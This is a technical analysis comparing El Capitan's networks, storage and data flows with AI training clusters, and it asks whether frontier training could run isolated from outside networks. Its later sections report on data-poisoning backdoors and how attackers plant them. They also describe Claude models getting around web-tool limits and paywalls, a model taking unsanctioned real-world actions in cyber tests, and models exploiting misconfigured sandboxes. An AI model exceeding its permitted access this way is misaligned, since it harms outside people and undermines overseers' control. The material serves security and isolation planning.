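Training loads the network much more heavily than the rocket simulation. A chip in the 70-billion-weight example sends about 77 GB per second, against an average of 0.02 GB per second in the rocket run. The tsunami code comes closer when its blocks are smallest, at very roughly 1 GB per second, because its steps are short. The gradient exchange in training is not far above that, at about 4 GB per second. A weapons code that solves for radiation in many rounds could also communicate heavily, but its boundary traffic would still go mainly to nearby blocks.

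### The networks

Every machine here has at least two levels of network. Very fast links join the chips in a small group, and a slower network joins the groups. The speeds below are rated maximums in one direction, in gigabytes per second. Vendors often quote network speeds in gigabits, each one-eighth of a gigabyte, or add both directions. The last column is the speed of the network between groups divided by each chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

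| Chip and machine | Chips in a fast group | Speed per chip within the group | Speed per chip between groups | Megabytes per second between groups, per teraflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (Sierra) | 2 | 75 | 6.25 | 50 |
| MI300A (El Capitan) | 4 | 384 | 25 | 25 |
| H100 server | 8 | 450 | 50 | 51 |
| B200, rack system | 72 | 900 | 50 | 22 |
| B300, rack system | 72 | 900 | 100 | 40 |
| Trainium2, linked servers | 64 | 500–640 | 25 | 37 |

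According to LLNL, Sierra's nodes used EDR InfiniBand, a type of network built for supercomputers, with very short delays. Each node's four GPUs shared two ports of 100 gigabits per second each. The switches formed a fat tree, in which traffic between distant nodes goes up through higher levels of switches and back down. A full fat tree has as much capacity at the top as at the bottom, but Sierra's had half as much at the top. This saved money and suited programs in which each node communicates mostly with its neighbors.

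El Capitan uses Slingshot-11, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise network based on Ethernet, with one port for each accelerator. Wilfong and colleagues give each port's speed as 200 gigabytes per second, but the rated speed is 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second. The network's switches are divided into groups, and every group has direct links to every other, a layout called a dragonfly. A message needs at most three hops between switches: one inside its own group, one to the destination group and one inside that group.

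ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* reported that Livermore filled only the lower half of the space the cabinets provide for switches. Laboratory staff told the site that their codes had enough bandwidth without more switches, and they used the upper half for storage. That fits the 6 ÷ n rule, because large blocks need little communication. It is weaker evidence about how El Capitan would handle AI training, since the staff were describing their own codes.

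AI sites use both InfiniBand and Ethernet between groups. Meta built two clusters of about 24,000 H100s each in 2024, one with each network, and trained large models on both. The original Colossus in Memphis uses Ethernet. Google instead links its TPU chips directly to their neighbors in a three-dimensional grid, and its Ironwood generation can join 9,216 chips this way.

Relative to computing speed, El Capitan's links between groups are slightly faster than those of the B200 systems and more than half as fast as those of the B300 systems. The links inside its nodes are about as fast, relative to the chips, as those inside a B300 rack, but they connect each chip to only three others, compared with 71 in the rack. Developers training a large model on El Capitan would have to keep tensor parallelism within four chips and rely more on pipeline stages. Expert parallelism would slow down more,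 because most tokens would have to cross the slower network between nodes.

The difference between halo exchange and all-reduce affects a machine's speed more than its isolation from outside networks. Both move data between chips in the same machine, so neither needs an outside connection. A training run's all-reduce traffic stays inside one building or campus unless the developer spreads the run over several sites.

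### Training across several sites

Developers spread a training run over several sites when no single site has enough power or chips. They usually put at least one complete copy of the model at each site, so that only gradients have to travel between sites.

Each site first adds up its own gradients and then exchanges the total. For a model with a trillion weights, a BF16 gradient is 2 terabytes. With two sites, the all-reduce formula gives 2 × (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1, so each site sends as much data as one full gradient. If a step takes 10 seconds and the exchange can run for the whole step, the link must carry 200 GB per second, or 1.6 terabits per second, in each direction. A few modern optical channels can carry this traffic, and one pair of fibers can hold many channels.

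Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber, a delay that hardly matters if it occurs once in a 10-second step. But tensor parallelism over that distance would be impractical. An 80-layer model needs 320 sums for each piece of a batch, and a 5-millisecond delay for each sum would add 1.6 seconds per piece.

OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had pretrained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centers at once. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes data-parallel training over several groups of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data center, with all copies of the model updating together at each step. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that a dedicated optical network connected its Fairwater site in Atlanta to other AI sites, including the one in Wisconsin, so that they could work on the same training job. The company said it had added 120,000 miles of fiber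 in the United States over the previous year.

DiLoCo, a training method that Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, needs much less bandwidth. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then combine the total changes in their weights and continue from the result. With 500 steps between exchanges, average traffic in the trillion-weight example falls from 1.6 terabits to 3.2 gigabits per second. The copies diverge between exchanges, which can make each step less useful, and developers have published little evidence about the method at the scale of the largest models.

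Google DeepMind reported a larger test in April 2026. It trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, less than the capacity of one network port on an El Capitan accelerator. The test used Decoupled DiLoCo, a version of DiLoCo in which a slow or failed site does not hold up the others.

Sites that train together need permanent links between them, which an isolated project would have to bring inside its protected network.

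### How jobs share the machines

Livermore divides its flagship supercomputers among many users. On Sierra, the main queue limited a job to 2,048 nodes and 24 hours, according to LLNL. A job in that queue could therefore use no more than 47% of the machine, and a calculation that needed more than 24 hours had to run as a series of jobs. Livermore reserved another 36 nodes for debugging and other interactive work, with a two-hour limit.

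Many of these jobs belong to ensembles, whose runs differ only in inputs such as the properties of a material. Exascale machines let researchers move from ensembles of one- and two-dimensional simulations to larger ensembles in two and three dimensions, according to Science & Technology Review's *Introducing El Capitan* (2024). The article also describes a MARBL fluid simulation on 256 nodes of El Capitan. The machine could run more than 40 jobs of that size at once, and ensemble members would not need to exchange data while they ran.

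A large pretraining run uses the same chips for weeks or months. DeepSeek-V3's took 2.66 million GPU hours on 2,048 GPUs, or about 54 days. Every copy of the model has to finish its part of a step before the weights change, so one slow chip can delay thousands of others. A failed chip can stop the whole job. The tsunami team on El Capitan also had to restart its simulation when a single GPU failed. Operators of both kinds of machine therefore save the state of long jobs regularly.

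The rest of an AI cluster's workload is more like Livermore's. Researchers run many smaller experiments to compare designs, often training small models with different settings, much as weapons designers vary the inputs to a simulation. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model improves by attempting problems and receiving scores, also divides into fairly independent parts. Many copies of the model write answers separately, and a smaller group of chips uses the scored answers to update the weights, then sends the new weights to the copies.

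## Storage and checkpoints

A checkpoint is the saved state of a long job. One for a simulation that fills El Capitan can exceed a petabyte. A language model with a trillion parameters has a checkpoint of about 16 terabytes, no matter how many chips train it.

### El Capitan's two tiers of storage

The larger tier runs Lustre, software that spreads files over many storage servers so thousands of nodes can use them at once. LLNL's *Parallel File Systems* gives its capacity as 359 pebibytes (PiB), or about 404 PB, and lists it among the laboratory's secure file systems. The Next Platform's *Blazing The Trail For Exascale Storage* reported a planned speed of around 2.5 TB per second before the machine existed, so the finished system may differ. The file system started empty when El Capitan moved to classified work. England, Tomaschke and Futral (2025), in *El Capitan Systems LC User Meeting*,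 warned users that no data on it would survive the move.

Sierra's file system held 140 PiB, according to LLNL's *GPFS File System*, and ran at 1.54 TB per second, according to The Next Platform. El Capitan's file system has about 2.6 times the capacity and, if the plan held, 1.6 times the speed. Computing speed grew far more. *Rabbit Storage for El Capitan* (Behlendorf and Faaland, 2023) compared Sierra's 125 petaflop/s with a projected 2 exaflop/s for El Capitan, a 16-fold increase, and noted that a file system 16 times as fast and 16 times as large would not be easy to build.

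The second tier, storage modules called Rabbits inside the compute cabinets, makes up some of the difference. Each Rabbit has an AMD processor and 18 solid-state drives, two of them spares, and connects directly to 16 compute nodes. Lockwood counts 704 Rabbits, eight per cabinet. A user guide from LLNL gives only two per rack, but a cabinet of 128 nodes needs eight if each Rabbit serves 16. A sample configuration in Flux's *Rabbit Near-Node Storage* shows 30.7 TB per Rabbit on a Livermore test system. If El Capitan's are the same size, they hold about 21.6 PB in total.

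Sierra also had fast local storage, with a 1.6 TB drive in every node and 6.9 PB in total. Bronis de Supinski, chief technology officer for Livermore Computing, told The Next Platform that jobs did not use it much. Each node could easily access only its own drive, which suited checkpoints but not files shared between nodes. The drive sat idle when a job didn't need it. A Rabbit can divide its drives among its nodes or combine them with those of other Rabbits.

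### A job's path through storage

A user who needs 100 TB of fast space adds a line to the job script specifying the amount and the type of file system. One type gives each node private space. Another is a temporary Lustre file system that can span many Rabbits and lasts only as long as the job.

Flux, the program that schedules jobs on El Capitan, passes the request to Hewlett Packard Enterprise's storage software, which checks it and works out what each Rabbit must supply. Flux then assigns nodes whose Rabbits have enough free space. It holds the job until the storage software has created the file systems, copied in any input files from the large tier and connected the nodes.

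During the run, the program writes its checkpoints to the Rabbits. Afterward, the nodes disconnect, and the storage software copies the user's chosen results to the large tier. It then deletes the temporary file systems, which frees the Rabbits for the next job.

This setup can fail before a job begins. In an example from Flux, a ten-thousand-node job waits a long time in the queue, then stops because one node can't reach its storage. Users can therefore set how many nodes a job may lose this way. Older codes can also skip the Rabbits and write directly to the large tier, but more slowly.

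### The Scalable Checkpoint/Restart library

Livermore has developed software to manage checkpoints since 2008. The Scalable Checkpoint/Restart library (SCR) stores them on fast drives in or near the nodes and makes extra copies, so that one failure doesn't destroy the latest checkpoint. It moves files to the large file system for longer-term storage. After a failure, it restarts the program automatically.

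Science & Technology Review's *Evolving at the Speed of Exascale* describes a test on Lassen, a smaller Livermore machine. The shared file system stopped getting faster at about 64 nodes, while SCR's speed kept rising in proportion to the number of nodes and was up to 1,000 times the file system's.

In the same article, Ramesh Pankajakshan, a Livermore computer scientist who ran an earthquake simulation on Frontier, Oak Ridge's exascale machine, said that a third of the computing time would be lost if checkpoints took 20 minutes of every hour without SCR. At that rate, 24 hours of calculation would take 36 hours, compared with about 24 hours and 24 minutes if checkpoints took one minute per hour. The 20 minutes is an illustration, not a measurement, and the article gives no corresponding figure for a weapons code.

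SCR normally runs on the compute nodes, where it competes with the simulation for processor time. Livermore has been adapting it to run on the Rabbits' own processors, so that the simulation can resume while SCR compresses, copies or deletes files.

### How much a simulation has to save

Each chip has its own block of cells, so a simulation's checkpoint grows with the machine. El Capitan could save at most the full contents of its memory at once. HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally* lists that memory as 5.4375 petabytes, which matches 44,544 accelerators with 128 gibibytes each if the unit is the pebibyte, making the total about 6.1 PB.

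Most codes save much less than the full contents of memory, because they can recompute many of the values. The basic state of the rocket exhaust simulation took up 10 bytes for each of its 113 trillion cells, for a total of 1.13 PB, or 18% of the machine's memory.

*Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (2025) describes a full production run on Frontier that followed four trillion particles of gas and dark matter through 625 steps in 196 hours. The program saved 150 to 180 TB after every step, or about once every 19 minutes. Each node first wrote to its own drives, which took tens of seconds per step, and a background program then moved the files to the shared file system while the simulation continued. The run wrote over 100 PB, yet reading and writing took only 2.6% of its time. Other background programs deleted old checkpoints to keep the disks from filling.

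Markidis and colleagues found that checkpoints added 6 to 9% to the running time of their plasma simulation in tests on 32 to 2,048 of El Capitan's accelerators. They considered it impractical to save every particle at every step of a large run, so they stored full data at only a few points.

### How much a model has to save

The copies of a model in pretraining are usually identical, so a checkpoint needs to save only one. Lockwood points out that the size of a checkpoint therefore depends on the model, not the cluster.

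Published figures range from about 12 bytes per parameter to the full 16 that training holds in memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts only the master copy of the weights and the optimizer's two running averages, at 4 bytes each, which gives 840 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters. At the highest figure:

10^12 parameters × 16 bytes = 16 TB

The table compares this checkpoint with the simulations. The last column uses the planned speed of El Capitan's Lustre file system.

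| Saved state | Size | Write speed needed to finish in one minute | Time at 2.5 TB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model | 16 TB | 0.27 TB per second | 6 seconds |
| Cosmology simulation on Frontier | 180 TB | 3 TB per second | 72 seconds |
| Rocket exhaust simulation on El Capitan | 1.13 PB | 19 TB per second | 7.5 minutes |
| All of El Capitan's memory | 6.1 PB | 102 TB per second | 41 minutes |

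El Capitan's large tier could save the model in well under a minute without using the Rabbits. Saving the rocket simulation that quickly would require the Rabbits, and saving all of memory might take longer even with them. Frontier's local drives are each rated to write about 2 GB per second. If the Rabbits' drives are similar, the 11,264 that hold data would together write about 22.5 TB per second and take four and a half minutes to save all of memory.

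### Storage in an AI cluster

Training software can avoid most of the pause by saving in two stages. Each chip copies its part of the checkpoint to the server's main memory, training resumes, and the server writes the copy to storage in the background. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) reports that this cut the pause from 28.6 seconds to 8.4 for a model with 3 billion parameters. The background write has to finish before the next save begins, so slow storage limits how often a developer can save.

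The pause does not have to grow with the model if more chips share the work. Spread over 4,096 chips, a 16 TB checkpoint is 3.9 GB per chip and takes about 0.4 seconds to copy at 10 GB per second. In practice, each chip has many separate pieces to copy when the model is large. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), this can make background saving slower than pausing training to write the checkpoint. Its remedy is to start the next training step before the copy to main memory finishes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar background system that had a negligible effect on training speed.

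The best public data on what training clusters ask of storage comes from Lockwood, in *A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training*, a set of 2026 slides. Lockwood, who works for the storage company VAST Data, analyzed 931 training jobs on 22 clusters, with models of 36 billion to 1.3 trillion parameters. The median job saved every 10 minutes and spent about a tenth of that time writing. The slides give a rule for the speed a cluster needs:

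minimum write speed = checkpoint size ÷ (interval × share of the interval spent writing)

For a 16 TB checkpoint, the median values give 16 TB ÷ (600 seconds × 0.1), or about 267 GB per second. Commercial systems already exceed this rate. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* reports a 2026 test in which 30 storage nodes from one vendor wrote checkpoints at 877.5 gibibytes per second, enough to save 16 TB in 17 seconds.

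Reading text for training takes very little bandwidth. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines pretraining at ByteDance. The dataset for one large text model was about 20 TB, and each server read roughly 9 MB per 8-second step. A dataset of images, video and text was about 6 PB, in more than three million files. Even with this dataset, the main delay came from decoding the images and video, not fetching them.

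Other AI workloads can be harder on a file system. Behlendorf and Faaland report that a 1,000-trainer run of Livermore's own neural network software crashed Sierra. They explain that machine learning makes many small reads at random positions, which shared file systems handle badly. To avoid this, AI sites usually copy the training data to drives inside the servers when a job starts.

Restarts produce the heaviest reads. In the design Lockwood describes, a few servers read one copy of the checkpoint and pass it to the rest over the cluster's network. In ByteDance's large text run, by contrast, each server read about 607 GB, and loading took 110 seconds. If the servers had eight GPUs each, even a 4,000-GPU cluster would have read about 300 TB, or 2.8 TB per second. Thousands of processes requested the same few files, and making extra copies of those files in advance cut loading time by 41%.

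Developers also keep older versions of a model so they can return to them if training goes wrong or compare them with later ones. Saving 16 TB every 10 minutes for 60 days produces 8,640 checkpoints totaling 138 PB, about a third of El Capitan's large tier. Keeping one per day would take less than 1 PB. The weights without the optimizer's data need only 2 TB in a 16-bit format.

Physics simulation puts more load on internal storage than AI training does, at least for saving work. The Frontier run wrote an average of about 140 GB per second over its eight days, while saving a trillion-parameter model every 10 minutes averages 27 GB per second. An AI site may need more total capacity if it trains on video or keeps its raw data. Raw data for frontier models can reach hundreds or thousands of petabytes before processing, according to *LLM training without a parallel file system* (Lockwood, 2025).

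Neither workload needs an outside connection to save or restore its state, so checkpoint traffic can stay inside the site. ByteDance, however, sends checkpoints between data centers because it tests partly trained models on older chips, which are often in a different data center. A developer that isolated its training would have to put its test machines inside the protected network too.

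## Data that enters and leaves the machine

The text used to pretrain a large language model would fit on a handful of disk drives, so its volume doesn't prevent a training cluster from being isolated from outside networks. Later stages of training are harder to isolate because they draw on software, web pages and human judgments from outside. Developers also have to make finished models available to customers, whereas the results of a weapons simulation can stay on the classified network.

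### What a weapons simulation takes in

A simulation starts from a description of the device's shape and materials. Meshing software then divides the shape into a mesh of cells. According to NNSA, users of Crosslink, a Los Alamos meshing tool, arrange large blocks over a three-dimensional shape, and the software generates the mesh. The description that enters the machine can therefore be far smaller than the mesh.

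The program also needs tables of material properties, such as how a metal's pressure depends on its density and temperature, or how often a plutonium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. For nuclear reactions, US laboratories use a public library called the Evaluated Nuclear Data File. An international group of institutions worked for seven years on the version released in August 2024. Los Alamos had a leading role, measured some of the plutonium data and helped test the library against experiments.

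Designers compare their simulations with results from other experiments. Some results come from Lawrence Livermore's National Ignition Facility, which uses lasers to create extreme temperatures and pressures. Others come from non-nuclear explosive tests at the laboratory's Site 300, where the Contained Firing Facility carried out its 200th experiment in fiscal 2025, according to the laboratory. The three weapons laboratories are also building an accelerator in a Nevada tunnel to observe explosives compressing plutonium. They already have records of the nuclear tests before 1992.

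The laboratories write the weapons codes themselves, but not all the software around them. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and AMD supply system software for El Capitan, and some supporting tools are open source, such as Canary, a Sandia program on GitHub that runs software tests. An isolated weapons computer therefore also needs a safe way to bring in outside code.

El Capitan generates most of the data it holds. The rocket exhaust simulation had a state of 1.13 petabytes, all calculated from starting conditions. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the machine can run 3,000 three-dimensional problems a day at standard resolution or 170 at high resolution. If each standard run saved 1 terabyte (an assumed figure), a day's runs would produce 3 petabytes, which would take about four weeks to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second link.

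Weapons designers work on the same classified network as the machine, so nobody has to carry the results away. They study them there and write up their conclusions for the annual assessment of the stockpile. Staff at other weapons sites can share data over the Enterprise Secure Network without putting it on the internet. Material for the public, such as a scientific paper, is small enough for a person to review before release.

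### The size of a text corpus

Because language models learn from a large part of the public web, it is easy to assume that a machine training one must be connected to it. In *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes pretraining on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. At 4 bytes per token:

36 × 10^12 tokens × 4 bytes = 144 TB

A link of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 GB per second:

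144 TB ÷ 1.25 GB per second = 115,200 seconds, or 32 hours

This corpus would fill less than 3% of El Capitan's memory and less than 0.04% of its large file system.

Four bytes per token is an approximation based on English text. Developers can store each token as a number instead of text. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,669 tokens, more than the 65,536 values a 2-byte number can take, so software would normally use 4 bytes per token, and the total would again be 144 TB.

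Over a 60-day run, 144 TB averages 28 megabytes per second, about 2% of what the link can carry. The whole corpus can also be in place before the run begins, so pretraining itself needs no outside connection.

Newer models with published figures trained on similar amounts of data. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* trained on 33 trillion tokens, or 132 TB at the same four bytes per token. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained several models on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, or 88 TB at that rate. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team released 21.6 TB of training data, about a quarter of that estimate, probably because the released files are compressed and may leave out some sources that are already public. The leading US companies don't publish such figures, but a corpus ten times the size of Qwen3's would still cross the link in about two weeks.

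A growing share of pretraining text comes from other models. The K2 Team generated about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Web and question-answering text makes up only 5.29 TB of its release. The Qwen Team used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code, and to extract trillions more from PDF-like documents. An isolated site could do this work itself if it already had a capable model and the source documents.

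### One-way links and screened media

An ordinary link would end the isolation, because data could also leave through it. A data diode carries data in one direction only. In a common design, the outside end has a light source, the inside end has only a light detector, and an optical fiber joins them. A site with this connection isn't air-gapped in the strictest sense, but an attacker who takes over every computer inside still can't send a model or any other data out through the fiber.

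Most network software relies on the receiver to confirm what has arrived, which a diode makes impossible. The outside computer instead splits each file into numbered pieces and adds redundant data so the inside computer can rebuild lost pieces. The outside computer also sends a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. The inside computer recalculates the checksum and rejects the file if the two don't match. Staff can then request the file again by telephone, or the sender can routinely transmit everything twice.

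Manufacturers commonly rate data diodes at 100 megabits to 10 gigabits per second. At the top rate, sending Qwen3's corpus would take 38 hours with 20% redundant data, or 64 hours if it were sent twice. A single 1-gigabit diode would need 13 days with no redundant data, but a site could run several in parallel.

Staff can also carry the data in on hard drives. Five 30 TB drives would hold the corpus, and each would take about 33 hours to read at 250 megabytes per second. The drives should then stay inside, because a drive that leaves could carry stolen data.

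Before the data goes in, a separate screening computer checks it for malicious software. It can compare files with known malware, reject unexpected file types and convert documents to simpler formats. At an assumed 100 megabytes per second, one screening computer would need 17 days to check 144 TB, and ten would need less than two days. Plain text is easier to make safe because the screening software can remove everything that isn't text. Programs, drivers and firmware need much more scrutiny because the machine will run them.

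### Images, video and new data

Models that also learn from pictures and video train on much more data. ByteDance's 6 PB dataset is about forty times the size of Qwen3's text, and Lockwood puts unprocessed data at hundreds or thousands of petabytes.

| Data | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon's released data | 21.6 TB | 2 days | 4.8 hours | 29 minutes |
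| Qwen3's corpus | 144 TB | 13 days | 32 hours | 3.2 hours |
| ByteDance's image, video and text dataset | 6 PB | 1.5 years | 56 days | 5.6 days |
| Raw data before processing | 1,000 PB | 250 years | 25 years | 2.5 years |

Ten 10-gigabit diodes in parallel could bring in the ByteDance dataset in under a week. Raw data at the upper end of the range would have to stay outside, at a connected site. That site would collect and filter the data and send in only the finished corpus. Trucks full of drives could move the raw data faster than a diode, but screening it all would be a large project in itself.

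Filtering training data outside the machine creates a security risk. The Qwen Team, for example, labeled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety, then used small test models to choose the best mixture. A thief who broke into the connected site where such work is done could learn which data the developer values and how it selects that data, but could not reach the trained model.

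Developers also refresh their text between runs, but it doesn't need to be completely current. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, and the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* gives February 2025 as the cutoff for its public internet data. With a gap of several months, a few extra days for transfer and screening would make little difference.

### Data poisoning

Screening for malicious software doesn't protect a model from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The usual worry is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input and then, for example, writes insecure code. Attackers can publish pages for crawlers to find, edit a public encyclopedia shortly before someone copies it, or buy an expired web address that an existing dataset still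 points to.

In published experiments, a few hundred planted documents were enough to create a simple backdoor, and the number needed stayed roughly constant as models and their training sets grew, so a larger training set offers less protection than one might expect. The experiments used models much smaller than today's largest and tested mostly harmless behaviors, such as producing gibberish. It is uncertain how well the results apply to subtler behaviors, or how often later training removes them.

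An error in a nuclear data table could also distort a simulation's results, but the sources of that data are known and specialists test it against experiments. Nobody can check 36 trillion tokens in the same way. At 250 words per minute, one person would need about 200,000 years to read them. Developers have to rely on automated filters and tests of the finished model.

Isolation limits what a poisoned model can do during training, since it can't contact the attacker. But a backdoor would still leave the site inside the finished model and could become active on customers' computers. Isolation also makes data easier to check, because the site has to work from a fixed copy. Staff can examine that copy for as long as they like, record checksums and return to the same files if they later find something suspicious. A page on the live web can change between when someone checks it and when a model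 reads it.

### Tools and software for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning depends on environments the model can interact with, as well as stored text. For K2-Horizon's largest model, developers trained separate versions for areas such as search, tool use and office-style knowledge work. Each version interacted with an environment, such as a software sandbox, a search engine or a simulated user, and a checking program scored the result. A sandbox lets the model run commands and change files without affecting the rest of the system.

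Sandboxes are among the easier things to copy into the machine. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service Amazon uses to create them. For a programming task, the service starts from an image, a stored package containing the operating system, the project's code and the software the project needs. The model works in one sandbox, and the trainer then applies the model's changes in a fresh copy and runs the project's tests. In two weeks, 122 training runs created 3.1 million sandboxes. Each run used only 24 to 88 different images, which the servers keep on their own disks, so the same stored files served thousands of attempts.

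The service blocks outbound network traffic from these sandboxes by default, so this kind of training already happens without live internet access. Yan and colleagues graded 500 known correct solutions under several conditions, and 11 of them (about 2%) got a different verdict when outbound traffic was off. A model could lose its reward for correct work, or gain one for bad work, because a test behaves differently offline. Before training starts, the service checks that each task's correct solution passes and that an empty one fails, and it removes tasks that don't meet both conditions. A developer could drop or repair the affected tasks without losing much.

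Amazon's service also shows why blocking traffic in software is weaker than having no connection. In one check, six sandboxes labeled as having no outbound access all reached the internet. Only a modified version of the service installed the block. The current version does not apply the label without the block. In another check, an unrelated program on the same cluster ran commands inside supposedly protected sandboxes, a weakness that an air gap around the whole cluster would not fix.

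The approach also works at a much larger scale. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, one cluster of the company's in-house system manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. The sandbox images sit on the company's shared file system, and servers load the parts they need. The system also records every command and its result, so if a training job stops partway, it can replay those results instead of repeating actions that might have a different effect the second time.

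An isolated developer would still need new software. The main public collection of Python packages takes up tens of terabytes, which a 10-gigabit diode could carry in hours or days. Copies of this and similar collections would cover most programming tasks, but they would need regular updates to fix security flaws and keep the model from learning outdated tools. Attackers sometimes plant malicious packages in these collections, so the developer would want to hold new releases for a while and test them on a separate system.

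### Web access

A developer can give the model a stored copy of the web and a search engine for it. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes web snapshots, typically captures two to three billion pages in each one, about 400 TB before compression. Transferring that much data would take under four days at 10 gigabits per second. A snapshot is enough for learning to look up facts, compare sources and follow links. It can't show today's news or respond when a model logs in, fills out a form or buys something. Developers can build imitation websites to teach those interactions, though a model trained on imitations may do less well on real sites.

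Another option is to cache the answers to requests in advance. In *From Correctness to Preference* (2026), the training software for one system intercepted the model's tool calls and returned cached results, which saved time and made the results more consistent. The experiment ran on only four H100s. A cache also helps only when it holds an answer to the model's request, and a model exploring freely will make requests nobody anticipated.

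Anthropic's experience in 2026 tests how much AI development depends on the live web. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which the company published on October 9, describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites. In some cases, Claude submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found to be minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company still cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

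The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made a similar change and no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. It had deliberately allowed access during a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

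A leading developer and a government tester therefore both decided that they could do at least part of this work offline. The evidence is limited, because both cases concern evaluations, and training usually needs many more attempts and a wider variety of tasks. Anthropic's measure was also a reversible suspension. But the reason for the suspension supports isolation, since a model under development can harm outsiders if it has a live connection. Software barriers help prevent such harm, but they can fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, and a review that found several misconfigured sandboxes. Models had exploited the errors but had not compromised any outside systems.

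### Human feedback and user data

People's judgments of answers the model has yet to write can't be copied onto the machine in advance. Usually, a model writes several answers to a question, people choose the best one, and training makes similar answers more likely. Companies often hire outside help for this. The Claude Haiku 4.5 system card lists data-labeling services among the sources of training data.

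An isolated developer could bring the raters inside, but it would have to vet them all and give them office space. It could also send answers out in batches and bring the ratings back. A batch of 100,000 answers at 4 kilobytes each is only 400 megabytes, but a thief could hide stolen data in it. The ratings would also apply to a slightly older version of the model by the time they returned.

Developers have been reducing their need for human ratings. For tasks that a program can't easily check, *DeepSeek-V4* describes using the model itself to grade answers against written criteria, with only a small set of human annotations. This grader can run inside the machine, but it may miss the same errors as the model it grades, so people would still have to check a sample of its grades.

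Records of how customers use a released model could enter through a diode, like any other data. They would arrive in batches, after the developer had removed personal information. But an isolated developer can't easily show an unfinished model to outside users and adjust it the same day.

| What training needs | Can a developer copy it inside in advance? | What still has to cross later |
|---|---|---|
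| Pretraining text | Yes | A new corpus for later models |
| Programming tasks and software packages | Yes, almost entirely | Updates and new tasks |
| Web pages and search | Partly | Fresh snapshots; live websites stay out of reach |
| Simulated users and model graders | Yes, if a capable model is inside | Criteria and human checks |
| Human ratings | Only for existing answers | Answers going out and ratings coming in, unless raters work inside |
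| Customer use of released models | No | Batches of records coming in |

Most of these transfers go inward, so a data diode can handle them. Human ratings are the main exception during training. A simulation also needs human judgment, but the designers who provide it already work inside the secure area.

### Releasing the finished model

A commercial developer has to deliver its model to customers, and the file is small compared with the data that produced it. The final weights of K2-Horizon's largest model, which has about 379 billion parameters, take up 758 GB. A 10-gigabit link could carry them in ten minutes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). At 16 bits each, its weights would take up 5.6 TB and need 75 minutes over the same link.

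This makes an authorized release simple, but it also makes theft simple if the machine has an outward connection. One defense is to make any outward channel very slow. At 1 megabit per second, sending K2-Horizon's weights would take 70 days, while sending the 400-megabyte batch of answers for human raters would take less than an hour. A thief could still steal the weights over several months, so staff would also have to inspect outgoing data. For authorized releases, the weights could be carried out on a drive, with several people approving each release.

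Once the weights are on servers that answer customers, the training site's air gap no longer protects them, and the developer depends on the security of every data center that runs the model. The developer could instead keep the weights at the training site and let only questions and answers pass through a gateway. However, a public gateway is a permanent two-way connection, and a flaw in it could expose the training site, so serving customers from separate machines is safer for that site.

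Isolation would still protect unreleased models, training checkpoints, and the code and experiment results that show how to build the next model. For a company that keeps its weights secret, these may include some of its most valuable material, because its newest model is usually its best. Developers that publish their weights have less to protect. DeepSeek-V4's weights are public, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's within eleven days of launch. The K2 Team released its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well as its weights, so it has few secrets for an air gap to protect, although isolation could still help prevent sabotage during training.

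## AI work on classified NNSA systems

NNSA laboratories have run large language models on classified networks since April 2025. Nearly all of this work runs on a few dozen to a few thousand accelerators and uses models that companies trained elsewhere. There is no known public record of a frontier-scale model pretrained on a classified machine. The largest language model training run the weapons laboratories have described used 64 accelerators, apparently on an unclassified system.

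An isolated machine can do four kinds of AI work. Pretraining from scratch needs by far the most data and chips. Fine-tuning and continued pretraining adjust finished weights with far less data. Inference, or running a finished model, requires only the weights and enough chips to hold them. The fourth kind uses surrogates, small neural networks that each stand in for one part of a physics simulation.

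| Case | Date | Accelerators | Network | Kind of AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vidya, Livermore | From 2019 | Not published | Not published | Surrogates and other small models |
| LLamaMe, Livermore | From April 2025 | About 28 on the classified side | Classified and unclassified | Inference |
| OpenAI's o3 on Venado | From August 2025 | 2,560 | Classified | Inference |
| Aires Tide | October 2025 to March 2026 | Venado and El Capitan | Classified | Inference, alongside physics simulation |
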